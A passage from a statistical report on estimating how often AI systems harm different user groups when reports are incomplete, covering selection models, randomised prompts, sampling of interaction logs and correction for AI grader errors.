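| Living in the central counties of large cities | 1.18 | Not recorded |
| Living in the poorest quarter of zip codes | 1.16 | Not recorded |
| Living in the richest quarter of zip codes | 0.87 | Not recorded |

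White patients had a lower rate than others in the US sample (ratio 0.82), but the hospital had too few records to rank racial groups consistently.

The insurance results are the most striking, but they are complicated by age. The Boston comparison included only patients on Medicaid or Medicare, so it largely compares younger women with older ones. Shanmugam and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of partner violence given the same symptoms depends on age, which violates one of PURPLE's assumptions. If an injury is less likely to indicate partner violence in an older woman, the true gap between the two insurance groups is larger than PURPLE estimates.

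The income results offer some support for the method. Uncorrected diagnosis rates showed no consistent trend with income, whereas PURPLE's estimates fell as income rose, as expected from earlier research. This suggests that doctors miss more cases among poorer women. But the corrected and uncorrected rankings were similar for race, insurance and marital status, so those results provide little evidence of whether the correction was right. The estimates also cover only women who went to an emergency department.

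Shanmugam and colleagues checked PURPLE's fit in two ways. They compared it with a model that allowed symptoms to have different effects in each group, and found that the two predicted diagnoses about equally well. They also checked whether the predicted and actual diagnosis rates matched within each group. They report a good match in the US sample, but the Boston results were imprecise because diagnosed cases were rare, and the check there left out groups with fewer than 500 test records.

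Passing the checks is weak evidence for PURPLE's assumptions, although failing one would be good evidence against them. The earlier example in which the system harmed B twice as often on every task would pass both checks. The checks may also miss problems they could detect in principle. In the original running example, B should send about 4 reports on simple tasks. If the system harmed B twice as often only on those tasks, B would send 7 or 8, and a standard test would miss the difference about half the time.

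Shanmugam and Pierson also tried PURPLE outside medicine in an earlier version of the work, *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions* (2021), using about 448,000 comments from news websites. Hateful comments that human reviewers had failed to label as hateful served as the unreported cases. PURPLE estimated that comments mentioning transgender, Black, Muslim or gay people were hateful most often. But the same sentence may be hateful about one group and harmless about another, which would violate the assumption that matching features carry the same risk in every group. The published paper omits this application but still suggests hate speech as a future use.

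### Weighting and post-stratification

An analyst who already knows how likely each kind of person is to respond can use a simpler correction, inverse-probability weighting, which counts each response as 1 divided by the probability of receiving it. For harm reports, this means dividing the number of reports by the reporting propensity, as before, which gives 60 ÷ 0.03 = 2,000 harmed people in B.

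Bekker and colleagues note that the usual form of this method does not work with positive and unlabelled data, because negative cases are never labelled. Harm reports therefore cannot represent the harmless interactions, however many there are. Their solution is to use the labelled cases to estimate how many unlabelled cases are positive, and to count the rest as negative. B has 60 reported and 49,940 unreported interactions. If 3% of harms are reported, the 60 reports imply another 1,940 harms among the unreported interactions, which leaves 48,000 harmless ones. The calculation is correct, but it requires the reporting propensity that the analyst was trying to find.

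Ratings are easier to use because satisfied users can respond too. Suppose users rate 1% of simple conversations with a chatbot and 5% of complex ones.

| | Simple | Complex | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 75,000 | 25,000 | 100,000 |
| Users satisfied | 90% | 60% | 82.5% |
| Ratings | 750 | 1,250 | 2,000 |
| Positive ratings | 675 | 750 | 1,425 |

Only 71% of the ratings are positive, because people rate complex conversations more often. Post-stratification corrects this by calculating satisfaction separately for each kind of conversation and weighting each result by how common that kind is, which gives 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 60% = 82.5%. Weighting each simple rating by 100 and each complex rating by 20 gives the same answer. Neither correction needs outside information, because the company can count the conversations and the ratings.

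Both corrections assume that satisfied and dissatisfied users with the same kind of task are equally likely to leave a rating. Suppose that in complex conversations, 3% of satisfied users and 8% of dissatisfied users leave one. The company still receives 1,250 ratings, but only 450 are positive, so it estimates satisfaction with complex tasks at 36% when the true rate is 60%. Harm reports are the extreme case because unharmed people never file them.

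Researchers on recommender systems call this problem "ratings missing not at random", because people's choice of which films or songs to rate depends on what they like. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) corrects for this by weighting ratings. According to *The Deconfounded Recommender* (2018), those weights require either ratings from a randomised trial or outside information about users and items. *The Deconfounded Recommender* uses only the ratings people chose to give and reports better recommendations, but this does not guarantee a correct average. Other methods use a few unbiased ratings to correct a large biased set, though *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) notes that unbiased ratings are expensive and scarce.

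### Correcting chatbot ratings

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) addresses the case where dissatisfied users respond more readily. For each topic, a company knows how many conversations took place, how many received a rating and how many ratings were positive. It doesn't know the share of satisfied users, which it wants to estimate, or how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond. That gives two equations with three unknowns, so many combinations fit the data equally well.

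Their solution is to add informative priors, which are starting assumptions that the data can adjust. They assume satisfied users leave a rating about 7% of the time and dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to leave one, with wide uncertainty around both figures.

They tested this on chatbot answers that GPT-4 had already scored, 62.5% of which counted as satisfactory. They sorted the prompts into 18 topics, dropped the roughly half that fitted none, and simulated which answers would receive a rating. The table shows how many percentage points each estimate was from the true value. The first column gives the limit on how much more often dissatisfied users could respond than satisfied ones within a topic.

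| Maximum response ratio | Raw ratings | Weighting by topic | Topic model, weak priors | Topic model, informative priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 10.9 | 12.5 |
| 3 to 1 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 24.1 | 4.4 |
| 10 to 1 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 33.0 | 7.7 |
| 30 to 1 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 35.9 | 12.9 |

Morandi and Viswanathan emphasise that the error was 4 to 13 points with informative priors and 22 to 33 without them. But the first range covers all four rows, while the second comes only from tests at a 10 to 1 response ratio, where the error with informative priors was 7.7 points. When satisfied and dissatisfied users responded equally often, simple weighting was almost exact and informative priors made the estimate worse.

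The test also favours the method because the assumed 7% response rate for satisfied users is exactly the average used in the simulation. A real company would not know that average. In 50 repeated simulations the model's 95% intervals always contained the true value, but they were typically about 40 points wide.

For a real product, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest setting the priors from the observed feedback. If 5% of conversations receive a thumbs-up and 10% a thumbs-down, they would assume that satisfied users respond 10% of the time and dissatisfied users twice as often. But those response rates match the feedback only if half of the users are satisfied. The method implies this whatever the feedback, because it starts by assuming average satisfaction of about 50%. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that the wide margins make this harmless for satisfaction between 30% and 70%. The feedback alone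 is compatible with satisfaction anywhere from 5% to 90%, so it can do little to correct a bad starting assumption.

A good fit to the observed feedback also cannot show that a model has separated harm from reporting. A simpler model that ignored the difference between satisfied and dissatisfied users predicted the observed feedback almost as well as the one with informative priors, but its estimate of the true satisfaction rate was off by 26 points.

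Both researchers work for Cisco, a technology vendor, and their evidence from real use comes from an earlier filing that one of them co-wrote, Gupta and Morandi's *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (2025). They cite a deployed system in which 34% of ratings were positive and the corrected quality estimate was 83%. The correction produced the 83% figure, so the gap between the two figures does not show that the correction was accurate.

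### Using praise to compare groups

Positive ratings may be more useful for comparing groups than for measuring overall satisfaction. Morandi and Viswanathan's equations imply that, in any group,

thumbs-down ÷ thumbs-up = (dissatisfied ÷ satisfied users) × (dissatisfied ÷ satisfied users' response rates).

If the last term is the same in two groups, it cancels when the analyst divides one group's result by the other's. B's members can then respond less often than A's without biasing the comparison, as long as they are equally reluctant to praise and to complain.

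In the running example, suppose that users report harm with a thumbs-down, and that 5% of A's unharmed users and 1.5% of B's give a thumbs-up. A then has 200 thumbs-down and 4,900 thumbs-up, while B has 60 and 720. Dividing B's ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up by A's gives (60 ÷ 720) ÷ (200 ÷ 4,900) = 2.04. This is the ratio of B's odds of harm to A's, and it is very close to the harm ratio of 2 because harm is rare.

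The comparison fails if something suppresses only complaints. B's members notice a smaller share of the harms they suffer, which reduces their complaints but not their praise. In the earlier breakdown, B's members were 0.3 times as likely as A's to report a harm, but 0.5 times as likely once they had noticed it. If the 0.5 also applied to praise, 2.5% of B's unharmed users, or 1,200 people, would give a thumbs-up. The estimate would then fall to about 1.2, which is the ratio for noticed harm only.

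## Can making reporting easier or harder identify the harm rate?

PURPLE needs a feature that affects harm but not reporting. A company can more easily create one that affects reporting but not harm, because it controls its own reporting form. For example, it could ask a random half of its users whether anything went wrong and leave the rest to find the form themselves. The system should harm both halves equally often, so any difference in the number of reports comes from how often users report the harm they experience. Economists have used variables like this since the 1970s to correct for selection bias.

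### Heckman's selection model

Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, treated selection as a term missing from an ordinary regression. The application was women's labour supply, where researchers see wages only for women who have jobs. The model has two equations:

outcome: Y = Xβ + ε

selection: the researcher sees Y only if Zγ + η > 0.

X and Z are recorded characteristics, β and γ are their effects, and ε and η stand for everything unrecorded. Heckman assumed that ε and η follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. If ρ is not zero, the people in the data differ from everyone else in ways the records miss, and their average outcome is

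Xβ + ρσλ(Zγ),

where σ is the standard deviation of ε. The last factor, λ, is called the inverse Mills ratio. It is large for people who were unlikely to enter the data and close to zero for people who were almost certain to. *Using Instruments for Selection to Adjust for Selection Bias in Mendelian Randomization* (2022) describes the usual procedure: estimate the selection equation, use it to calculate λ for each person, and then regress the outcome on X and λ.

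This model suits chatbot ratings because both satisfied and dissatisfied users can leave them. Suppose a company reminds a random half of its users to give a rating out of 10. Without a reminder, 10% of users respond and their average rating is 3.5. With a reminder, 40% respond and their average is 5.1. Under the normal distribution, λ is about 1.75 at a 10% response rate and 0.97 at 40%, so the average rises by about 2 points for each unit that λ falls. If everyone responded, λ would be zero, so the estimated average for all users is about 7.

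The reminder appears in Z but not in X, because it changes who responds without changing how satisfied they are. Without an excluded variable like this, λ depends on the same characteristics as the outcome, and only the assumed curve separates the effect of selection from the effects of those characteristics. *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) notes that Heckman's estimators can then perform poorly, and offers an alternative that needs at least one continuous characteristic. *Distribution Regression with Sample Selection* (2018) credits Manski with showing that even an excluded variable does not usually give a single answer without further assumptions. The ratings example relies on the assumption of a normal distribution.

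Heckman's model does not fit a file of incident reports. In that model, people with any outcome can enter the data, but only harmed people can file a valid report, so the outcome, harm, equals 1 in every valid report. If a prompt brings in eight times as many reports, their average is still 1. The two-step method would show no relationship between λ and the outcome, and would give a harm rate of 100% for all interactions.

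### A randomised prompt

Suppose the company asks a random half of B's users after each interaction whether the system harmed them, and this raises their reporting propensity from 3% to 24%. Their report rate then rises from 0.12% to 0.96%. The same two rates would also occur under the rival account of group B, in which there is less harm and more reporting.

| | B's true figures | Rival account |
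|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | 4% | 1.2% |
| Reporting propensity without the prompt | 3% | 10% |
| Reporting propensity with the prompt | 24% | 80% |
| Report rate without the prompt | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Report rate with the prompt | 0.96% | 0.96% |

Because the company chose the users at random, the harm rate is the same in both halves and cancels when the analyst divides one report rate by the other. The ratio, 8, is the prompt's effect on reporting. With 25,000 interactions in each half, the company would expect 30 reports without the prompt and 240 with it, so a standard 95% interval for that effect runs from about 5.5 to 11.7.

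The experiment also raises the lower bound on B's harm rate from 0.12% to 0.96%. Since the prompted propensity cannot exceed 100%, the ordinary propensity cannot exceed an eighth of that, or 12.5%. B's members were therefore not already reporting every harm, but the rival account is still possible because every harm rate from 0.96% to 100% fits the results.

Prompting can still narrow the range of possible harm rates, to the extent that it makes a higher minimum reporting propensity believable. An analyst might assume that at least 20% of harmed people report when asked directly, which would put B's harm rate between 0.96% and 4.8%. The earlier assumption that at least 2% report unprompted gave a range of 0.12% to 6%.

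Making reporting harder is less useful. If the company makes its form harder to find and reports fall by half, it learns that the change halved the share of harmed people who report, but not what that share was before. The lower bound on the harm rate does not rise, and the company misses harms it could have fixed.

Prompting both groups to report gives the analyst a second comparison between them. Suppose the prompt raises A's propensity to report from 10% to 40%, so that A's report rate rises from 0.2% to 0.8%. B's report rate was 0.6 times A's before the prompt and is 1.2 times A's after it. The reversal proves that the two groups respond differently to the prompt, but the analyst can't tell from it which ratio is closer to the true harm ratio. In this example, B's true harm rate is twice A's. Under the rival account, though, B's harm rate is 1.2% and A's is 2%, so the unprompted ratio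 of 0.6 is correct.

An unchanged ratio of report rates would not show that harmed members of the two groups are equally likely to report. If the prompt had doubled reporting in both groups, B's report rate would have remained 0.6 times A's, and B's harmed members would still have been only 0.3 times as likely as A's to report.

### Can a fitted model supply the level?

Some statistical models are meant to recover the level of the harm rate. *Identification in multivariate partial observability probit* (Poirier, 2014) extends a 1980 model for data that show only the product of two yes-or-no variables. Reports are data of this kind because each one requires both a harm and a decision to report it. The model has a separate equation for each variable, with normally distributed errors that may be correlated, and is fitted by finding the effects that best explain which cases have a product of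 1.

The two equations need different variables. Stata, a statistics software company, warns in *bivariate probit with partial observability* that the model is hard to estimate, and may not be identified at all, if both equations use the same ones. *Who presents and where?* (2020) applies the model to economics seminars, where the records show a visit only if a department invited a speaker and the speaker accepted. It assumes that a speaker's age affects acceptance but not invitation, which is debatable because departments may well care how senior a speaker is. A randomised prompt is a much safer choice of variable, because the company knows why some users saw it and others did not.

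Even with a perfect excluded variable, the data mostly identify relative effects. *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (Feinstein, 1991) gives an example in which the probability of evasion is p₀ times an exponential function of the taxpayer's characteristics, and the probability of detection is q₀ times an exponential function of the examiner's. The data identify how the characteristics change each probability, but they identify only the product of p₀ and q₀, not their separate values, just as report counts identify only the product of h and p.

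Feinstein adds that this is the only functional form for which the level formally cannot be recovered. Other curves flatten as a probability approaches 100%, so the amount of flattening can be used to estimate how close the probability is to 100%. But the data must vary enough to show the flattening. A single prompt gives only two report rates, which cannot determine the harm rate and the reporting propensities with and without the prompt, whichever curve is chosen.

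With a second prompt, the estimated harm rate depends on which curve the analyst chooses. Suppose B's report rate is 0.12% with no prompt, 0.96% with one and 3.05% with two. The analyst assumes that both prompts have the same effect, but must choose the scale on which the effects are equal.

| What each prompt does | B's propensity with 0, 1 and 2 prompts | B's harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies the odds of reporting by a constant (logit) | 3%, 24%, 76% | 4.0% |
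| Shifts a normally distributed willingness to report by a constant (probit) | 2%, 18%, 56% | 5.4% |
| Multiplies by a constant the rate at which people get round to reporting | 4%, 30%, 97% | 3.2% |

All three versions reproduce the report rates, so we can't use the data to choose between them. The first two rows differ by more than a third, yet few analysts would be confident about whether willingness to report follows a normal or a logistic curve.

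In *A Bayesian partial identification approach to inferring the prevalence of accounting misconduct*, Hahn, Murray and Manolopoulou (2014) tested a version of Poirier's model on simulated data about firms that cheat and sometimes get caught. The estimates were accurate when the simulation followed the model's assumptions, but badly wrong when the true relationships were wavy instead of straight, even though the data still had different variables for cheating and for getting caught.

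For real US firms, Hahn and colleagues therefore stated their assumptions about detection and varied them. Regulators had cited firms for misconduct in only 0.5% of 25,889 firm-years between 2004 and 2010. Hahn and colleagues estimated that at most 15% of firms cheat, assuming that regulators catch 30% of cheating on average. They stress that this figure depends largely on the 30% and on an assumed cap on any firm's probability of cheating. Their assumptions also affected which firms seemed more likely to cheat. At first, firms with more cash seemed less likely to cheat and firms with higher income more likely. Both patterns reversed once they assumed that cash makes misconduct harder to discover and that high income attracts scrutiny.

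Feinstein estimated tax evasion using detailed audits of US tax returns for 1982 and 1985. One equation modelled how much income each taxpayer hid, and the other modelled what fraction the examiner found, with a separate detection rate for each of the 43 busiest examiners in each year. The average examiner found about half of the hidden income. Feinstein put evasion by people who filed returns in 1982 at $47 billion, close to the tax authority's estimate of $46.2 billion, which relied mostly on re-examining returns with extra information.

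Other results are less encouraging than that agreement. The estimated detection rate of the best examiners ranged from about 75% to over 90% across versions of the model. Examiners also appeared worse at finding overstated deductions than unreported income, although deductions leave a paper trail and are generally thought easier to check. Feinstein advises caution about the absolute rates and suggests giving some outstanding examiners a set of reference cases to help determine them. Incident reports would support a weaker analysis than the tax data did, because they lack a record of who examined each interaction.

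### Extrapolating to full reporting

If reporting were complete, the report rate would equal the harm rate and the choice of curve would not matter. Events occasionally make reporting in a field nearly complete. After the Enron scandal destroyed the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, other auditors re-examined its clients. Hahn and colleagues cite a study that used these re-examinations to estimate that between 4.74% and 15% of US firms engaged in misconduct.

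When that hasn't happened, researchers can try to extrapolate. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) wanted to know what share of white and Black defendants in New York City would miss court or face a new arrest if judges released them all before trial. Records show this misconduct only for the defendants judges released, about 73% of the total. If defendants were assigned to judges more or less at random, and one judge released everyone, the misconduct rates among that judge's white and Black defendants would give the answer. No judge released everyone, but some had adjusted release rates above 90%.

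Arnold and colleagues used data on 595,186 cases and 268 judges. Separately by race, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, then extended the pattern to a release rate of 100%.

| Method | White defendants | Black defendants | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 6.2 |
| Quadratic curve | 31.9% | 39.4% | 7.5 |
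| Local linear fit | 34.6% | 43.6% | 9.0 |
| No extrapolation | 20.4–43.7% | 23.1–53.6% | −20.6 to 33.2 |

The last row assumes nothing about detained defendants, so its ranges run from the case where none of them would have committed misconduct if released to the case where all of them would have. Extrapolation makes these ranges much narrower, though the estimated gap still varies by almost half depending on which line is fitted. Arnold and colleagues tested the method on a quantity they could calculate for everyone, the misconduct predicted from a defendant's recorded characteristics. The extrapolations came close to the true averages, although the 95% interval from the local linear fit narrowly excluded the true average for white defendants.

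Prompts that encourage reporting to different degrees could serve the same purpose as judges with different release rates, but a file of reports does not show the reporting rate under each prompt. Courts know how many defendants each judge saw, so they can calculate that a judge released, for example, 90% of them. A company does not know how many people its system harmed, so it cannot tell whether a prompt brought the reporting rate to 24% or 80%, or how far it has to extrapolate to reach 100%.

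A question that everyone can answer solves this problem. If the company asks users to say yes or no to whether the system harmed them, unharmed users can respond too, and the response rate is known. Suppose random variation in rewards produces these results for group B:

| Response rate | Respondents who say yes |
|---|---|
| 20% | 7.2% |
| 50% | 6.0% |
| 80% | 4.8% |

The points lie on a straight line that reaches 4%, B's true harm rate, at full response. Without extrapolating along that line, the company can only use the 80% response rate to place B's harm rate between 3.84% and 23.84%, because the 20% of users who didn't respond could all be unharmed or all harmed. Pretrial misconduct is common enough that a range this wide is informative. But for a rare harm, the company would need almost everyone to respond, or a good reason to trust the extrapolation.

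Even if everyone responded, the reports would include only the harms that people noticed, so with the earlier breakdown the estimated harm ratio would again be 1.2 instead of 2.

### Randomised incentives in surveys

Surveys provide the best evidence on whether this kind of extrapolation works, because some can be checked against official records. *Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection* (2024) notes that variables that affect only selection are hard to find. Researchers therefore sometimes create one. In a follow-up to the US housing experiment Moving to Opportunity, for example, researchers randomised how hard they tried to reach each participant.

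*Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) studies a survey about work during Norway's first Covid-19 lockdown. Statistics Norway invited a random sample of 10,000 adults, most of them online, and randomly varied their chance of winning a prepaid card worth about $110. Of those invited online, 45.7% took part with no incentive, 47.5% with a 1% or 5% chance of winning, and 51.6% with a 7% or 10% chance. Tax and employment records covered everyone, including those who never answered.

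Higher participation made the estimates less accurate. In the full population, 57% had a job before the lockdown, compared with 63% of participants who received no incentive and 68% of participants offered the larger incentives. A straight line through the two participant figures would reach about 108% employment at full participation. This is a rough calculation from the published averages, and Dutz and colleagues did not fit such a line. It shows how badly extrapolation can fail when incentives raise participation by only 6 percentage points and almost half the population still does not participate. Bounds that use the random incentives without extrapolating put employment between 34% and 83%, a range that contains the true figure but is too wide to be much help.

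Incentives are more reliable for detecting bias than for removing it. If average answers differ between incentive groups, that is a sign that participation is related to people's circumstances. Dutz and colleagues estimate that 32.3% of people who took part only because of the larger incentives had been furloughed or lost their jobs, compared with 3.4% of those who would have taken part anyway. The two kinds of participant did not differ detectably in age, sex, schooling or immigrant status, and weighting by those characteristics often increased the bias.

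Dutz and colleagues say standard corrections failed because people had two different reasons for not answering. Some saw the invitation and decided that the reward was too small, while others never saw it. Incentives mainly persuade people who saw the invitation, whereas reminders can reach people who missed it. The two changed the mix of participants in opposite directions. A model that allowed for both reasons gave narrower or more accurate results than existing methods.

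People fail to report AI harms for similar reasons. In the earlier breakdown, some of B's members did not know where to report, and others knew but did not bother. A pop-up form would mostly help those who did not know, and a payment would mostly persuade those who did not bother. If the two kinds of people suffer different harms, a company that tests only one of these measures could extrapolate in the wrong direction.

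### When a prompt changes more than reporting

*A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024), which studies the gender gap in entrepreneurship, explains that random incentives must affect response rates without affecting the responses. The Norwegian survey seems to have met this condition. Answers about applying for unemployment benefits matched official records 98% of the time, and this rate barely varied with the incentive. But people know whether they applied for benefits, while they often have to judge whether an AI system harmed them, and a prompt can influence that judgement.

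Suppose the prompt leads one in 400 unharmed users to report something outside the definition of harm, such as a slow answer. A group that the system never harmed would then have a report rate of 0.25%, which the analyst would wrongly treat as a lower bound on its harm rate. If this happened only in group A, A's prompted report rate would rise from 0.8% to about 1.05%. B's rate would stay the same but go from 1.2 times A's to 0.92 times A's, so A would again look like the worse-affected group. Such reports are less likely if the prompt asks about a specific event, such as whether the system deleted a file, than if it asks whether the user had a problem.

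A prompt to report can also change the harm rate. If the company asks users to report bad medical advice before they act on it, some will check the advice and avoid the injury. If this halves the harm rate, an eightfold rise in reports would mean a sixteenfold rise in reporting propensity. The company can avoid this problem by asking after users have acted on the advice, though some will have left by then.

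Even a prompt that meets the condition can raise overall reporting by different factors in two groups whose members respond to it in the same way. In an earlier example, everyone reported 17% of serious harms and 3% of minor ones. Half of A's harms were serious, and all of B's were minor. Suppose the prompt raises these reporting propensities to 56% and 24% in both groups. A's overall propensity then goes from 10% to 40% and B's from 3% to 24%, the same fourfold and eightfold increases as before. The groups differ only in how serious their harms are, but an analyst might conclude that B's members had been afraid to complain and that the prompt reassured them. Counting serious and minor harms separately would reveal the mistake.

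## What does checking a sample of unreported interactions add?

Prompting users changes how many of them report a harm, but it does not show how many harms remain unreported. A company that logs interactions can estimate this more directly by having reviewers check a random sample for harm, including interactions nobody complained about. Because the sample is random, a group's reluctance to report does not affect the result.

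### A random sample in the running example

Suppose reviewers check 2,000 interactions from each group and recognise every harm. They should find about 40 harms in A and 80 in B, for estimated harm rates of 2% and 4%. The estimated harm ratio is 2, with a 95% interval from roughly 1.4 to 2.9, so B almost certainly has the higher harm rate. Reports alone could not have established this, however many there were.

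An analyst can also use the sample to estimate the share of harms that each group reports. Dividing the report rates by the harm rates gives 0.2% ÷ 2% = 10% for A and 0.12% ÷ 4% = 3% for B. After allowing for chance in both the reports and the sample, the 95% intervals are about 7% to 14% for A and 2% to 4% for B. Dividing the rates is more precise than counting how many harms in the sample had led to a report, because it uses all 200 of A's reports. Only about 4 of A's 40 harms in the sample would have led to a report, which gives an interval from 3% to 24%.

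Once the company knows the propensities, it can use reports to track harm rates between checks. If B's reports rose from 60 to 90 with the same exposure, then at a propensity of 3%, its harm rate would have risen from 4% to 6%. The company would need to repeat the check occasionally in case the propensity had changed. Reviewers should use the same definition of harm for the sample as the company uses for reports. They should not know which interactions users reported, since knowing about a complaint might make them look harder for harm.

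The precision of the comparison depends mostly on how many harms the reviewers find. If A's harm rate is 2% and the true harm ratio is 2, a sample of about 1,200 interactions per group has an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant difference. If the true ratio is 1.2, the sample needs about 21,000 interactions per group to have the same chance. Small groups need their own samples, because a group with 1% of the exposure would contribute only about 40 interactions to a general sample of 4,000.

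### Rare harms and harms outside the log

If a harm occurs once in 100,000 interactions, a sample of 2,000 has only a 2% chance of containing any cases. If reviewers find none, the analyst can say with 95% confidence only that the harm occurs in fewer than about 0.15% of interactions (3 ÷ 2,000), a limit 150 times the true rate. Reviewers would have to check 4 million interactions to find about 40 cases. Group A has only 100,000 interactions, so checking all of them would turn up about one case.

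For harms this rare, reports are often the better source, because users see every interaction and reviewers see only a few. A company could estimate reporting propensities from a sample of common harms and apply them to reports of rare ones. But people report serious harms more readily. If A's members report 10% of common harms but 50% of a rare, serious harm, using the 10% figure would overestimate the rare harm's frequency fivefold. The estimated ratio of the groups' harm rates would still be right if the ratio of their propensities were the same for both kinds of harm.

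Other harms happen after the interaction, so the log doesn't record them. A chatbot's log may show bad advice about a medicine but not whether the user followed it. Reviewers can count the bad advice, but the groups may differ in how often they follow it. If 10% of A's members and 30% of B's act on bad advice, comparing only the advice would put the ratio of B's harm rate to A's at a third of its true value.

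### Checking more where harm is likely

Reviewers can find more harms for the same effort with a two-stage design. The company first sorts all interactions by how suspicious they look, perhaps using a classifier, a program that predicts which ones were harmful. The classifier might flag 5,000 of B's 50,000 interactions, for example. Reviewers then check a large share of the flagged interactions and a small share of the rest.

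| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions | 5,000 | 45,000 |
| True number of harms | 1,550 | 450 |
| Interactions checked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harms found | 310 | 10 |
| Interactions that each checked one represents | 5 | 45 |
| Estimated harms | 1,550 | 450 |

The reviewers find harm in 320 of the 2,000 interactions they check, or 16%, which is four times B's true rate. Weighting corrects this by counting each flagged interaction in the sample as 5 and each unflagged one as 45. The estimate is then 310 × 5 + 10 × 45 = 2,000 harms, with a 95% interval of about 1,700 to 2,300. A simple random sample would need almost twice as many checks to get an interval this narrow.

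A poor classifier makes this estimate less precise but does not bias it, provided reviewers check some of the unflagged interactions. If they checked only flagged ones, they would miss 450 of B's harms, and more if the classifier worked badly on B's dialect. Reports are little help in choosing which interactions to check, since B's 60 reports cover only 3% of its harms.

Online platforms can use a continuous version of this design. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives each item, such as a Pin on Pinterest, its own probability of selection. An AI model then judges whether the selected items break the rules. Dividing each violation by the item's probability of selection keeps the estimate unbiased. The method also weights items by how often people saw them and can give separate results for segments of the platform.

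Two-stage sampling still cannot precisely estimate how common a very rare harm is. Suppose 100 of 10 million interactions are harmful, and a good classifier places 90 of them among the 10,000 most suspicious. Reviewers check all 10,000 and find the 90. They then check 2,000 of the other 9.99 million and almost certainly find nothing, so the total could be anywhere from 90 to about 15,000. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when experts' plausible range for a harm spans more than two orders of magnitude, as this one does. A narrower range requires an assumption about how many harms the classifier misses.

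### Asking people who did not report

In 1946 the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed a way to deal with people who ignore postal questionnaires. Interviewers visit a random sample of them, and those answers represent everyone who did not reply. A company can treat reports in the same way. Suppose it contacts the people behind 1,000 of B's 49,940 unreported interactions and finds that the system harmed 39 of them. The estimate for B is then

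60 + 49,940 × 39 ÷ 1,000 = about 2,000 harmed people.

Asking people can uncover harm that happened later, which a check of the log cannot. But like the surveys of AI harm discussed earlier, it misses harms that people never noticed, and some people will not answer. Suppose 60% of harmed people and 30% of unharmed people respond. The company would then estimate about 3,800 harmed people in B and 3,700 in A, when the true figure is 2,000 in each. The estimated harm ratio would still be about 2, because the response rates are the same in both groups. If harmed members of B were less willing to respond than harmed members of A, the ratio would be wrong as well.

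Road safety researchers have surveyed the general population about unreported crashes. For NHTSA's *National Telephone Survey of Reported and Unreported Motor Vehicle Crashes* (2015), interviewers asked 32,734 people in 2009 and 2010 about crashes in the previous year. After weighting, 29.3% of crashes had not been reported to the police. The share was 35.6% for crashes that only damaged vehicles and 15.4% for crashes that injured the respondent. The interval for injury crashes is wide, from 10.9% to 19.8%, because interviewers found only 77 unreported injury crashes from more than 320,000 phone numbers.

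Reporting rates in the survey also differed between groups. Among people with medical costs from a crash, 72.4% of Hispanic people said it had been reported to the police, compared with 91.0% of others. Police records would therefore make the rate of such crashes among Hispanic people look about a fifth too low relative to everyone else's. The figures were 79.4% for people under 35 and 94.0% for older people. NHTSA looked for differences in many subgroups and listed only the statistically significant ones, so some may be due to chance.

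The survey probably missed many unreported crashes. Its response rate was 37% for the screening questions and 15% for the crash interviews, and people forget minor crashes or prefer not to mention them. An earlier study around Washington, DC, used cars fitted with equipment that recorded 82 crashes, of which only 15 were reported. NHTSA points out that 49 of the 82 were trivial events such as hitting a kerb. Of the other 33, 18 (55%) went unreported, well above the survey's 29%. The recorded sample was small and local, but it did not rely on drivers to remember or admit their crashes.

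### Correcting for graders' mistakes

Reviewers also make mistakes, whether they are people or AI models. A grader's sensitivity is the share of harmful interactions it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless interactions it leaves unflagged. The usual correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator of 1978, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for AI graders, is

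harm rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This is the earlier formula for reports that include false ones, except that sensitivity replaces the reporting propensity and 1 − specificity replaces the false-report rate. The advantage of a grader is that the company can measure its sensitivity and specificity by running it on interactions that people have already judged.

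In the example below, an AI grader catches 90% of A's harms but only 60% of B's, perhaps because it misreads B's dialect. Its specificity is 98% for both groups.

| | Group A | Group B | Ratio, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 2% | 4% | 2 |
| Share the grader flags | 3.76% | 4.32% | 1.15 |
| Corrected using A's error rates for both | 2% | 2.64% | 1.32 |
| Corrected using each group's own error rates | 2% | 4% | 2 |

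Only the correction with separate error rates recovers the harm ratio. If the grader caught just 40% of B's harms, it would flag B less often than A. False alarms bring the ratio closer to 1 even when the grader has the same error rates for both groups, because they add about two percentage points to each group's flagged share. If the grader caught 90% of the harms in each group, the uncorrected ratio would be 1.47.

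When harm is rare, the correction depends heavily on specificity. At A's harm rate, an error of one percentage point in specificity shifts the estimate 49 times as far as the same error in sensitivity. Most of the human checking should therefore go to harmless interactions. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method for allocating the human-labelled sample to narrow the final interval.

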